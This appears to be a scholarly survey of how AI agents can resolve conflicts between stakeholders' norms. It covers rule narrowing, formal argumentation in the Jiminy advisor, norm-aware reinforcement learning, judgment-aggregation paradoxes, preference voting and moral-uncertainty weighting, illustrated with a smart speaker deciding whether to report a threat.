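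The evidence for graph colouring is thin. Joyce tested only the versions that drop norms, using randomly generated conflicts among 16 norms, and did not test curtailment. Colouring can also discard more norms than necessary. In one graph of six norms, using the fewest possible colours leaves the agent with two norms when it could have kept three. Because each line in the graph joins only two norms, the graph also cannot represent a contradiction that arises only when three norms are combined, which Feng and colleagues' tool can find.

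### What a stakeholder loses when someone narrows a rule

Ozaki and colleagues assume that stakeholders accept that their rules may have exceptions, which is often true. Whoever wrote the police rule may never have thought about children and may welcome the correction. But a shopkeeper who has lost a lot of stock to twelve-year-olds may have written the same rule with children in mind. The program would narrow her rule in the same way, because the wording does not show that she meant to include them.

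She could try to make her view explicit by adding the rule "call the police if a child does something illegal". But this follows from her general rule, so it makes the set redundant and the algorithm returns nothing. Ozaki and colleagues suggest removing redundant rules beforehand. If the designer does this, the program deletes the rule she added to include children and then narrows her general rule to adults.

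The same thing happens to the further rule in the paper's example, which requires the robot to call the police if the child is unsupervised, because it also follows from the original police rule. After the clean-up, the robot alerts the parents of an unsupervised child, although one stakeholder explicitly wanted the police. A safer procedure would keep such rules and treat them as evidence of a real disagreement.

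Preferring specific rules also rewards people for writing them. Suppose the household wants the speaker to alert the police about threats. The manufacturer adds a rule that the speaker should alert the company's helpline instead if the customer's account is active. The program then narrows the household's rule to threats heard while the account is inactive, so the speaker might never alert the police. This result meets all six conditions, including the requirement that some version of every stakeholder's rule survive.

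Rewritten rules can also outlast the reason for the change. If the manufacturer later withdraws its helpline rule, the household's rule should apply to active accounts again, but the narrowed version no longer contains the original wording. Olson and colleagues object to rewriting norms partly because long chains of edits are hard to maintain. This is another reason to keep the stakeholders' original lists, because the algorithm can quickly recompute the common ground from them.

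Automatic narrowing is still useful because the program can draft an exception and show the stakeholder a concrete case that it would change. The shopkeeper, for example, would say whether the robot should alert the parents instead of the police when it catches a twelve-year-old stealing. If she says yes, her rule was missing an exception. If she says no, she and the author of the parents rule disagree about how the robot should treat children, and the designer should not hide the disagreement by editing her rule.

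## Settling contradictions by comparing arguments

When stakeholders really disagree, the designer can leave their norms unchanged and have the agent compare the reasons on each side whenever the norms clash. The Jiminy, the advisor that Liao and colleagues propose for the smart speaker, does this with formal argumentation. This branch of logic represents reasons as arguments that can defeat one another, and is used to determine which arguments an agent can accept together.

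### Arguments, defeats and extensions

An argument starts from facts and applies one or more norms to reach a conclusion. Alcaraz gives the example of a self-driving taxi that has a customer to pick up. Three arguments bear on whether it may stop:

- **No stopping:** the car is on the road, so it must not stop.
- **Taxi:** the car is a taxi, so it may stop briefly to let customers in.
- **Parking:** there is a parking spot nearby, so the exception for taxis does not apply.

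The parking argument defeats the taxi argument, and the taxi argument defeats the no-stopping argument. Nothing defeats the parking argument, so the agent accepts it and rejects the taxi argument. That leaves nothing against the no-stopping argument, so the agent accepts it too and drives on to the parking spot.

An argumentation framework is a pair $(A, R)$, where $A$ is a set of arguments and $R$ lists which argument defeats which. A set $S$ defends an argument $a$ if, for every $b$ that defeats $a$, some $c$ in $S$ defeats $b$. An extension is a set that defends all its members, none of which defeats another. The parking and no-stopping arguments form an extension because the first defends the second against the taxi argument. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced these definitions in 1995.

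In the Jiminy, one argument attacks another when their conclusions conflict, but it defeats the other only if it is at least as strong. Observed facts are strongest, and both institutional facts and permissions are stronger than obligations. Without this ordering, the agent could engage in wishful thinking, such as concluding that a company has registered in Norway because it ought to. Two obligations are equally strong unless somebody ranks them.

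### Preferred and grounded extensions

If two arguments defeat each other, there is more than one way to form an extension. A preferred extension is as large as possible, so the agent can't add another argument without breaking the rules. The grounded extension is more cautious. To build it, the agent starts with the arguments that nothing defeats, adds those they defend, and continues until there is nothing left to add.

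*Deep Learning for Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (2020) gives a small example with two preferred extensions, $\{a, c\}$ and $\{a, d\}$, and the grounded extension $\{a\}$. An agent that uses preferred extensions can accept $a$ with either $c$ or $d$, but has to choose between them. An agent that uses the grounded extension accepts only $a$ and gets no guidance on $c$ or $d$. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, as *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory* (2018) explains, so this more cautious agent never has to choose between extensions, but it may get no answer to the question it needed to settle.

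Liao and colleagues use preferred extensions for the speaker because the grounded extension often contains no obligations. On their definition, the speaker faces a moral dilemma if its extensions contain obligations that clash. Otherwise, the Jiminy recommends every obligation that appears in at least one extension.

### The speaker's four levels

A Jiminy needs no elaborate reasoning when everyone agrees. If a smart building that runs a hospital detects smoke and all the stakeholders' norms call for the fire alarm, it simply recommends the alarm. The speaker's stakeholders do not agree, so the Jiminy starts from the arguments that each of them can build alone:

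| Argument | Fact | Conclusion | Stakeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The manufacturer made the speaker | Comply with the law | Law |
| Privacy | The speaker collects user data | Protect privacy | Household |
| Reporting | The speaker has found a threat | Report the threat | Household |
| Collection | The speaker has found a threat | Collect data without permission | Manufacturer |
| Registration | The manufacturer is registered in Norway | It does business legally in Norway | Manufacturer |

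The Jiminy also needs a list of contraries, which sets out which conclusions count against which. Some entries work in only one direction:

- Protecting privacy and complying with the law count against each other.
- Protecting privacy and collecting data without permission count against each other.
- Collecting data without permission counts against complying with the law, but not the reverse.
- Protecting privacy counts against reporting the threat, but not the reverse.

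At the first level, the Jiminy considers each stakeholder alone. The law's argument is for complying with the law, and the manufacturer's is for collecting data without permission. The household has two arguments, but its privacy argument defeats its reporting argument, which leaves an obligation to protect privacy. Each of the three stakeholders' obligations conflicts with the other two.

The second level pools the arguments. There are now two preferred extensions, which give the speaker a choice between two options:

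- collect data without permission and report the threat;
- protect privacy.

The collection argument makes reporting possible by defeating the privacy argument. Neither option includes complying with the law, because the collection argument also defeats the law argument. Only the privacy argument could defend the law argument, but the two clash. Two of the three original clashes have disappeared because the law's only argument has dropped out, not because the stakeholders agree.

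Every obligation here has at least one argument against it, so the grounded extension contains none of them and would give the speaker no guidance. Under Liao and colleagues' definition, this is not a dilemma, because an empty list of obligations cannot contradict itself.

At the third level, the Jiminy pools the norms themselves, so one argument can use norms from several stakeholders. This creates a sixth argument, that the speaker must comply with the GDPR, because the manufacturer's norm on registration now triggers the law's GDPR norm. Complying with the GDPR and collecting data without permission count against each other, so the new argument can defend the law argument against the collection argument. There are now three options:

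- comply with the law, report the threat and comply with the GDPR;
- collect data without permission and report the threat;
- protect privacy and comply with the GDPR.

Pooling the norms has made matters worse. The number of clashing pairs of obligations has risen from two to five.

The Jiminy then turns to its own rules, which rank the stakeholders according to the context. In the example there are three. If the speaker collects data, the law ranks above the manufacturer. If there is a threat, the law ranks above the household, and if there is no threat, the household ranks above the law. The speaker has found a threat, so the law outranks both of the others, which changes the defeats as follows:

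1. The law argument now defeats the privacy and collection arguments, and neither defeats it in return.
2. The GDPR argument also defeats the collection argument without being open to attack from it.
3. The Jiminy has rejected the privacy argument, so nothing stands against the reporting argument.

Only the first of the three options remains. The Jiminy tells the speaker to comply with the law, report the threat and comply with the GDPR. The speaker does not protect its users' privacy, and it does not collect data without their permission.

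In this example, the reporting norm came from the household, not the law. The law's higher rank helped only by removing the household's other norm.

Stakeholders may disagree about whether a ranking rule applies, for instance about whether a situation is life-threatening. Liao and colleagues therefore require the facts behind a ranking to survive everyone's objections before the ranking takes effect. This prevents a stakeholder from raising its own rank with a claim that others have successfully contested. But the safeguard works only if another stakeholder has supplied a norm that contradicts the claim.

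### A permission that settles the matter earlier

The Jiminy can stop at the third level in the variant where the law permits the speaker to leave privacy unprotected instead of requiring it to follow the GDPR. Nothing changes at the first two levels, because the law's norms alone cannot establish that the manufacturer does business legally in Norway. Once the Jiminy pools the norms, the manufacturer's registration triggers the permission. Liao and colleagues say that the resulting argument defeats both the privacy and the collection arguments. The only remaining option is to comply with the law and report the threat, so nobody has to rank the stakeholders.

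It makes sense that a permission to leave privacy unprotected defeats the privacy argument. It is less clear why the permission should also defeat the argument for collecting data, and the published list of contraries does not explain this. If the permission defeated only the privacy argument, the collection argument would survive and defeat the law argument. The Jiminy would then tell the speaker to collect data without permission and report the threat.

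In either case, combining norms from different stakeholders leaves the speaker with one option. Whether this happens depends on what the norms contain. Liao and colleagues leave finding the conditions that guarantee each level removes every dilemma to future work.

### How much depends on the list of contraries

The stakeholders share the list of contraries, which has at least as much influence as their norms. The most questionable entry treats complying with the law, including a privacy law, as contrary to protecting privacy.

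Suppose the designer deletes this entry and keeps everything else, including the rule that the law outranks the household during a threat. The law argument still defeats the collection argument, but it no longer defeats the privacy argument. No other argument can defeat the privacy argument, so it stands and defeats the reporting argument. The Jiminy now recommends complying with the law, protecting privacy and complying with the GDPR, so the speaker does not report a plot to kill many people.

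The same entry causes trouble when the speaker has established that there is no threat. The household then outranks the law, and its privacy argument defeats the law argument. As a result, the Jiminy recommends protecting privacy and complying with the GDPR, but not complying with the law.

The one-way entry about reporting is also odd. If protecting privacy counts against reporting what people said, then reporting it presumably counts against protecting their privacy. If the designer makes this conflict run both ways and also deletes the entry about the law, the privacy and reporting arguments defeat each other. Ranking the stakeholders can't help because both arguments belong to the household, so the dilemma remains unresolved after all four levels.

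This last version is probably closest to the disagreement people would have about a real speaker. The designer could list the daughter and her parents as separate stakeholders and rank them, but the argumentation does not help the designer decide who should rank higher.

### Who writes the ranking rules

Liao and colleagues also assume that somebody has supplied the ranking rules. In their extended abstract, they say only that the source of these rules depends on the domain. If the designer had ranked the household above the law during a threat, the same six norms and list of contraries would have led the Jiminy to tell the speaker to protect privacy and comply with the GDPR.

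"The Jiminy Advisor" compares its stakeholders to countries in international law, which also have no agreed ranking, but notes that each country's law has its own rules for cross-border cases, whereas the Jiminy has a single set for everyone. A designer could ask each stakeholder when it would give way to the others. A household might well agree to defer to the law when lives are at stake. However, stakeholders' rules for giving way could conflict too.

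The method for ranking arguments also has a strange effect when an argument combines norms from several stakeholders. To compare two arguments, the Jiminy ignores any stakeholder who contributed to both. The GDPR argument uses norms from the law and the manufacturer, and the collection argument uses only the manufacturer's. Removing the manufacturer from both sides leaves no stakeholder behind the collection argument, so the GDPR argument counts as stronger by default, even if the designer ranks the manufacturer above the law.

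An earlier version of the Jiminy ranked values instead of stakeholders. Liao and colleagues illustrated it in 2019 with a smart home that detects marijuana in a teenager's room. The law's norms call for alerting the police, but the parents' and the manufacturer's norms oppose it. Comparing the arguments leaves two preferred extensions, one for alerting the police and one against.

The designer's list of values puts legality first and health last. To choose between the extensions, the home also needs a way to compare sets of values, and the 2019 paper considers two:

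- Under the "democratic" principle, one set is at least as good as another if it can match each value in the other set with one that is at least as important. The home alerts the police, because only their side appeals to legality.
- Under the "elitist" principle, one set is at least as good as another if all its values are at least as important as some value in the other set. Both sides appeal to health, the lowest value, so they tie.

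A family would probably find it easier to discuss whether legality matters more than privacy than to discuss whether the law outranks the household. But they would also have to choose between the two principles, and few families have a view on that.

For home assistants, *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) instead draws on contractualism, the view that people should act in ways they can justify to one another. It uses structured argumentation to compare the reasons of the people involved, because a decision's legitimacy depends partly on whether someone could justify it to all of them. An assistant built this way would at least give the daughter a reason she could dispute, instead of telling her that her household ranks below the law.

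### All or nothing

The Jiminy either accepts an argument or rejects it, so during a threat its recommendation leaves out the privacy norm entirely. Joyce objects that argumentation lets an agent settle a conflict only by accepting one norm or the other. The household might be content for the speaker to send the police one recording and keep the rest private. To recommend that, the Jiminy would need "share the recording of the threat" and "share other recordings" as separate conclusions, but the example has only "protect privacy".

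This is a weakness of the example more than of argumentation itself. A designer could divide the privacy norm into narrower norms, but the list of contraries would then be longer. That list already has a large effect with only five possible obligations, so somebody would have to check the longer one carefully.

### Public norms, deadlines and growth

Liao and colleagues give several replies to worries about bias and cost, one of which is that each stakeholder's norms are public, so the others can scrutinise them. If the manufacturer wrote a norm that allowed it to record everything, the household could find out and object. This helps with biased norms, but the speaker's decision depended just as much on the ranking rules and the list of contraries, so a designer should publish those too.

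Publicity also has a drawback for the stakeholders. Alcaraz suggests that a manufacturer may have agreements with other companies that affect its norms, and that rivals in the debate could use what the manufacturer discloses against it.

A successor project may reduce this problem. The University of Luxembourg's *A DJ for Machine Ethics* describes the Dialogue Jiminy, which a team is developing from 2025 to 2028. According to DJ4ME's *Organization*, the software models of the stakeholders will try to persuade one another in a dialogue, and the team will study their strategies. A stakeholder's model could hold back an argument until it was useful. It is unclear whether this would benefit the household, since a manufacturer can presumably afford a model with better strategies.

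In response to worries about ranking, Liao and colleagues say that the Jiminy uses it only as a last resort. For sensitive applications, the stakeholders can agree to accept the first level that has no dilemma. This avoids favouring anyone unnecessarily, and may also avoid using one stakeholder's norms to support a rival's conclusion. This approach would have worked in the variant with the legal permission. In the main example, however, every level before the ranking had a dilemma, so the ranking decided the case.

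The amount of computation is another concern. Each level adds arguments or defeats, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the number of candidate extensions can grow exponentially. For example, 30 separate pairs of arguments that defeat each other produce $2^{30}$ preferred extensions, or more than a billion. Finding the grounded extension takes much less computation. Alcaraz found it in an average of 6 milliseconds for a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks.

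For urgent decisions, such as those of a self-driving car, Liao and colleagues suggest starting at the first level, moving up until a deadline, and then using the best answer so far. They expect higher levels to give better recommendations in general, and the speaker example gives some reason for caution about stopping early. If time ran out after the second level, the speaker would be choosing between two options that didn't include complying with the law. The option that the Jiminy finally recommends does not appear until the third level.

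### Training a taxi under the advisors

Alcaraz moves most of the reasoning to a training period. His system, π-NoCCHIO, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. During training, software models of the stakeholders judge the results of each action:

1. The agent acts, and the program turns the new situation into facts, such as "the car is on the road".
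2. For each norm, the program collects the stakeholders' arguments about whether it applies.
3. It computes the grounded extension, using a ranking of the stakeholders to break ties.
4. If the norm is in the extension and the agent has broken it, the agent receives a violation signal of −1. Otherwise the signal is 0.
5. The agent updates two separate estimates for the action it took, one of the reward it can expect and one of the violations.

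Before the speaker acts, a Jiminy compares arguments about what the speaker should do. π-NoCCHIO instead compares arguments about whether a norm applies, after the action. The agent can therefore learn that a seemingly harmless action tends to lead to a violation later.

When the agent chooses an action, it first keeps only those with the fewest expected violations. It then picks the one with the highest expected reward. Alcaraz illustrates this with a taxi whose customer is waiting beside a city road, where the speed limit is 50 km/h and there is a parking spot nearby:

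| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. If each violation only subtracted 10 points, it would stop on the road and still net 90 points. A larger penalty would fix this case, but a large enough reward could outweigh any penalty, so Alcaraz keeps the two estimates separate.

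#### The taxi experiments

Alcaraz tested the system on a 10-by-10 grid. The taxi earned 100 points for taking a passenger to a building and lost points for taking too long. Three norms prohibited driving on the pavement, exceeding the speed limit and stopping on the road. The models of two stakeholders, the taxi company and law enforcement, supplied arguments about exceptions. One passenger waited on the road and another at a parking spot, where the taxi lost 5 points for picking someone up.

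The taxi trained for 2 million steps, which took about ten minutes. In the first version of the test, called Taxi-A, it learned to avoid violations and scored 77, while the best possible score without a violation was 79. It lost 2 points because it could not tell when morning was about to end and took an unnecessary step back while waiting.

Taxi-B removed the time penalty until the taxi had a passenger and added a reward for picking one up. The taxi reached the best possible score of 140.5 without a violation, but it did so partly by waiting until evening, when an exception allowed it to drive faster. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance.

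The other two versions tested how flexible the system was. In Taxi-C, the program sometimes cancelled the exception to the speed limit at random, as a human operator might, and the taxi learned to obey. Taxi-D offered a shortcut across a small piece of pavement. An agent that tolerated one expected violation took the shortcut and earned more than the strict agent, which avoided it.

These results show that an agent can learn to follow norms whose exceptions depend on several stakeholders' arguments. They are weaker evidence that it would cope with real disagreement, because the grid was small, there were only two stakeholders, and in both Taxi-A and Taxi-B the taxi could finish its job without breaking any norm. Alcaraz also compared only two versions of his own agent, so the experiments do not show how much the advisors improved on simpler methods.

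#### What training changes for the speaker

After training, the designer can remove the stakeholders' models from the device, which keeps their norms private. Investigators can reconnect the models after an accident to find out which norms applied. An operator can also switch some of the learned norms on or off.

But the agent cannot follow a norm that was not part of its training. If a household bought a second-hand speaker, someone would have to retrain it to replace the old owner's norms with the household's own, which a Jiminy would allow without retraining.

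Because π-NoCCHIO uses the grounded extension, it treats a norm as if it did not apply when stakeholders' arguments about it defeat each other and the ranking does not break the tie. The agent may then break the norm without receiving a violation signal. That may be acceptable for a dispute about stopping on the road, but it is a risky default for a norm about reporting threats.

The system helps even less when both norms clearly apply. A speaker that has heard a real plot must break either its privacy norm or its reporting norm, and the basic version of π-NoCCHIO counts either as one violation. If nothing else separates the two actions, the speaker will choose whichever earns more reward. Alcaraz suggests ranking the norms or giving them different weights. Someone would then have to decide how many privacy violations are as bad as one unreported threat.

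## Combining judgments by voting, weighting or fair agreement

When a Jiminy ranks its stakeholders, the one at the top can overrule all the others. A designer who wants every stakeholder's judgment to count could have them vote instead. Liao and colleagues reject majority rule for the Jiminy. Majority rule can lead a group to conclusions that contradict each other, even when every member is consistent.

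### How majorities contradict themselves

Suppose the law, the household and the manufacturer all accept one rule: the smart speaker should report a threat if it is both credible and grave, and otherwise stay silent. The speaker picks up a possible threat, and they vote as follows:

| Stakeholder | Credible? | Grave? | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Household | Yes | No | No |
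| Manufacturer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each stakeholder applies the rule correctly. But the majority holds that the threat is credible, that it is grave and that the speaker should not report it, which breaks the rule they all accept.

Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts, as List and Pettit (2002) explain in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. In their example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both a valid contract and a breach. The defendant is liable if the judges vote on those two issues separately, but not if they vote directly on liability.

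A majority can even accept every condition for a decision that everyone opposes. In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They would do it only if the danger is serious, the guard works and everyone can bear the loss of pay. Each employee rejects a different condition and accepts the other two, so every condition has majority support, although all three employees oppose giving up the pay rise.

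List and Pettit prove that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. They consider methods that meet three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the method works for any combination of views, as long as each person's own views are rational.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which view.
- **Systematicity:** the method treats every question alike, and the result on a question depends only on people's judgments about that question.

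No such method can guarantee a rational result. Here, a result is rational if, for every statement, the group accepts either the statement or its negation, but not both, and also accepts whatever follows from the statements it has accepted.

The speaker example shows why. "The threat is credible", "the threat is grave" and "it is not both" each have two supporters, so a method that ignores who cast each vote and treats all questions alike must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting all three is also a contradiction, because rejecting "it is not both" means accepting that the threat is both credible and grave, but the method has also rejected the statement that it is credible.

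Writing the norms as defeasible rules does not easily avoid this. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) cites a proof that a similar impossibility holds in non-monotonic logics, where new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. It also cites work showing that majority voting gives consistent results in some other non-classical logics.

### Ways out and what they cost

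List and Pettit consider six ways out, each of which requires giving something up. They dismiss two of them, which would let the group contradict itself or ignore what follows from its own judgments. A third is for people to bring their views closer together before they vote, which is a matter for deliberation. The other three change how the group reaches its decision.

The group can vote only on the premises and work out the conclusion from them. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) notes that a designer can set up this procedure so that the outcome is always consistent and complete. In the example, the speaker would report the threat. The procedure seems natural when everyone has agreed on the rule, but people may disagree about which questions are the premises. The household may be more certain that the speaker should not call the police on a family member than of any estimate of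 gravity, and reason backwards from that conclusion.

Voting on premises also rewards lying. The household believes the threat is credible but does not want the speaker to report it. If it votes "not credible", the majority on that question flips and the speaker stays silent, and nobody else can check whether the household voted as it believes.

Another option is to appoint someone to decide whenever the votes contradict each other, possibly with a right of appeal. List and Pettit compare this to a company where the directors decide but the shareholders can revolt. The Jiminy's ranking of stakeholders is a similar solution that does not treat everyone equally.

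Finally, the group can require very broad support before it accepts a statement. With $k$ questions, requiring the support of more than $(k-1)/k$ of the stakeholders guarantees consistency. For three questions, that is more than two thirds, so three stakeholders must all agree. In the example they are not unanimous on anything, so the group has no view on whether to report. List and Pettit think most groups that worked this way would get nothing done.

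Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, propose using a language model to turn people's written explanations into logical statements, each with a confidence weight. A solver then looks for the consistent set of statements with the highest total weight.

A method of this kind would not settle the speaker example if the weights were equal. The law, the household and the manufacturer each give three answers, and adopting any one stakeholder's set would agree with five of the nine votes. The weights have to break the tie, so the decision may depend on how confident each stakeholder sounds to a language model.

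### Voting on what a self-driving car should do

The best-known voting system in machine ethics is for self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built it from the Moral Machine's data, which contained about 18 million choices by 1.3 million people. It works in four steps:

1. Ask people to choose between pairs of outcomes.
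2. Learn a model of each person's preferences from those choices.
3. Combine the individual models into one.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the combined model to predict how everyone would rank the options, and apply a voting rule.

Each outcome is a list of 23 numbers, such as how many elderly women or how many dogs would die. A person's model gives each number a weight, and the weighted sum, plus random noise, is the person's score for that outcome. The third step averages the weights over all 1.3 million people, because a car has only a split second to decide.

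Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, with this kind of model, the outcome with the highest average score is a winner under all the common voting rules. They regard this as a satisfying answer to which rule to use. But the rules agree partly because the averaging has already removed most of the disagreement. If half the population gives privacy a weight of +3 and the other half −3, the average is 0, the same as for a population that doesn't care about privacy. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns about this in language models, where a single moderate answer can hide clusters of people with incompatible values.

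The combined model picked the same winner as a slower vote among the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging the models therefore loses little compared with counting their votes, but this reported accuracy doesn't show that the models represent people correctly. The average person had made only about 14 choices. In a simulation, models learned from 30 choices per person found the right winner 84.3% of the time.

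The researchers acknowledged these limits and proposed voting only for cases that neither engineering nor the law could resolve. Some of them later worked on a version for a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees voted on which organisations should receive it. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models built from their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. This version is much closer to what a shared ethical base needs, because the voters knew the subject and had a stake in the result.

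#### What happens to a minority

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines what averaging does when a population consists of two disagreeing groups. Even if everyone is honest, the smaller group wins less than its proportionate share of the disputes.

Under their formula, a 30% minority wins about 26% of the disputes if the two groups rank half of all pairs of options the same way, and about 13% if they agree on only one pair in six. The minority therefore wins the smallest share of disputes when it disagrees most with the majority, which is presumably when it cares most about having a say.

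Things get worse if the groups exaggerate, because the majority can report weights that move the average wherever it likes, whatever the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues find that a stable outcome (in pure strategies) does not always exist, but when one does, the majority wins every dispute.

One alternative is to pick a voter at random and do what that person wants. Nobody gains by lying about their preferences, and a 30% minority wins 30% of the disputes on average. A lottery would be hard to defend for deciding whether to report a bomb plot, though a family might accept one for choosing a film.

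Later work tries to give each group a fair share over a long series of decisions. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) points out that people use a decision rule many times, so its fairness depends on how it treats voters across all those uses. This approach suits everyday questions, such as which recordings the speaker should keep. But most households will never have to decide what the speaker should do about a plot to kill many people, so whoever loses that decision cannot expect another chance to win it.

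### Votes hidden in a language model's training

A designer who uses a language model has already adopted a voting rule, perhaps unknowingly. In the standard method of training on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a single score to each answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that when people disagree, the resulting ranking matches the Borda count, which gives each voter's lowest-ranked option 0 points, the next 1, and so on.

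The Borda count favours options that few people dislike, even over the majority's first choice. Suppose five people rank what the speaker should do about a threat:

- Three prefer alerting the police, then alerting the household, then staying silent.
- Two prefer alerting the household, then staying silent, then alerting the police.

Alerting the police gets 6 points, alerting the household gets 7 and staying silent gets 2. Alerting the household wins, although three of the five people put the police first. That may be a reasonable compromise, but it depends on including silence, which is nobody's first choice. Without that option, alerting the police wins by 3 points to 2.

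Majority preferences can also form a cycle, with one majority preferring the police to the household, another preferring the household to silence, and a third preferring silence to the police. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that such cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows, if their preferences can take any form. A single score for each answer cannot represent a cycle, because some answer must score highest.

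A model can also choose a voting rule while people are using it. Suppose a mother and daughter ask it to pick one of two privacy settings. The mother rates the first setting 10 and the daughter rates it 2, while both rate the second 5. The first setting has the higher total, but the second has the higher minimum rating. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) points out that if nobody has specified a rule, a model that recommends one setting also decides whether the total or the minimum matters more.

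Developers could deliberately choose the rule for combining judgments. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that training on human feedback rarely uses methods from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences. It suggests treating the choice of a model's written principles as an election in which the candidates are values and several can win. Voters could elect a set of values that represents different groups, though some of those values might conflict.

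### Weighting norms and theories

Alcaraz's suggestion of giving norms different weights has a precedent. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, gave a simulated cleaning robot four weighted norms: keeping the rooms clean (1), not talking to people while they are speaking (5), avoiding damage to itself (200), and not letting people get hurt (40,000). The robot can suspend a norm when it cannot follow them all, but each suspension adds a penalty equal to the norm's weight. It will therefore interrupt someone to warn them about a dangerous mess.

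The numbers come from the designer, so they do not represent a group that disagrees. Work on moral uncertainty gives weights to whole ethical theories instead. Each theory $t$ gives every action $a$ a score $t(a)$, called its choiceworthiness, and has a credence $c(t)$ between 0 and 1. The credences add up to 1. They can stand for one person's confidence in each theory or for the share of people who hold it. The expected choiceworthiness of an action is

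$$EC(a) = \sum_{t} c(t)\, t(a),$$

and the agent takes the action with the highest total. This rule is called maximising expected choiceworthiness.

Suppose 60% of stakeholders judge the speaker by consequences and 40% by its duty to keep confidences. The first theory gives reporting a score of 1 and silence 0, and the second does the reverse. Weighted by stakeholder share, reporting scores 0.6 and silence 0.4, so the speaker reports.

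This method can take account of how much is at stake, which a simple vote cannot. A small group that thinks an action is terrible can outweigh a large group that slightly prefers it. But the scores have to mean the same thing in every theory, and it is unclear how anyone could establish that. If the people who care about confidences keep the same opinion but score it from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, silence scores 4 and the speaker stays silent.

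The designer could put every theory on the same scale, for example by giving its best option 1 and its worst 0. This stops people from gaining influence by choosing larger numbers. It also gives two theories with equal credence the same influence, even if the choice is trivial under one and a matter of life and death under the other.

Without such a limit, one extreme theory can decide the outcome. Suppose 1% of stakeholders hold a theory that scores any breach of confidence at −1,000,000. This lowers the weighted score for reporting by 10,000 points, which the other 99% cannot offset with scores between 0 and 10. Philosophers call this the problem of fanaticism, and Szabo and Modgil acknowledge that maximising expected choiceworthiness is vulnerable to it. Removing extreme theories would solve the problem, but somebody would have to decide which theories are extreme, and an absolute ban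 on torture might count as one.

### Letting context change the weights

Szabo and Modgil object to fixed credences for a different reason. Surveys usually ask people about simplified dilemmas in which the consequences are certain. A real agent often has to guess the consequences, so it should give less weight to a theory that relies on predicting them.

In one example, a small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient in one room or a supply of insulin in another. The robot can be fairly sure of saving the patient. The insulin could save many people, but only if the blockade continues, which the robot cannot predict well.

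Their solution is to give each theory a separate credence for each action. A contextual feature $g(a,t)$, between 0 and 1, represents how well theory $t$ can judge action $a$ in the circumstances. The agent multiplies the original credence by this number and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$c_a(t) = \frac{g(a,t)\,c(t)}{\sum_{s} g(a,s)\,c(s)}.$$

If there are several contextual features, the agent multiplies the original credence by all of them. A more cautious version instead uses whichever is smallest among the features and the original credence.

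In the hospital example, utilitarianism starts with a credence of 0.6 and a duty-based theory with 0.4. Szabo and Modgil set the feature for utilitarianism's view of the left room to 0.1, which reduces its credence there to about 0.13. The robot then goes to the patient in the right room. It would have gone there even with the original credences, because they also assume that the duty-based theory gives the right room 3 points and utilitarianism gives the left room only 1. The right room would then score 1.2 and the left room 0.6.

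#### When every theory loses

Credences that vary by action can produce a stranger result. Suppose the speaker can alert the police or alert the household first, and two theories with equal credence score the options like this:

| | Alert the police | Alert the household first |
|---|---|---|
| First theory (consequences) | 10 | 8 |
| Second theory (duties) | 2 | 1 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 6 | 4.5 |

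Both theories prefer alerting the police. Now suppose the speaker can predict fairly well what the household would do, but not what armed police would do. The designer sets the contextual feature for the first theory's view of alerting the police to 0.1 and leaves the others at 1. For that action, the first theory's credence falls from 0.5 to about 0.09 and the second theory's rises to about 0.91. The new total for alerting the police is

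$$\tfrac{1}{11}\times 10 + \tfrac{10}{11}\times 2 \approx 2.73.$$

Alerting the household still scores 4.5 and wins, so the speaker does the opposite of what both theories recommend. The more cautious version leads to the same choice, by 4.5 to 3.33.

This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires an agent to prefer one action to another if every theory does. Most people who study voting treat the principle as a minimum requirement. Szabo and Modgil prove that the violation can happen with any method that responds to credences in the usual way, if the context can change those credences freely.

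They argue that this is acceptable because it is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in parts of the data reverses when the parts are combined. The standard example is admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six largest departments but a lower rate overall, largely because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. In the speaker's case, the theories correspond to departments and the scores to admission rates. Alerting the police scores better under each theory, but most of its weight now falls on the theory that gives low scores to everything.

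The comparison explains the arithmetic well but is a weak defence of the decision. Someone choosing a department at Berkeley would look at that department's rate and ignore the overall figure. It is also unclear why doubts about one theory's prediction should count in favour of an action that no theory prefers.

The result also depends on the scales. If the second theory's views stayed the same but its scores were ten times as large, 20 and 10, alerting the police would win by about 19.1 to 9. A designer who worries about how the police will behave could lower the first theory's score for alerting them instead of the credence given to that theory. If the score fell below 8, the first theory would rank the household above the police, and the speaker would no longer be overruling a unanimous judgment.

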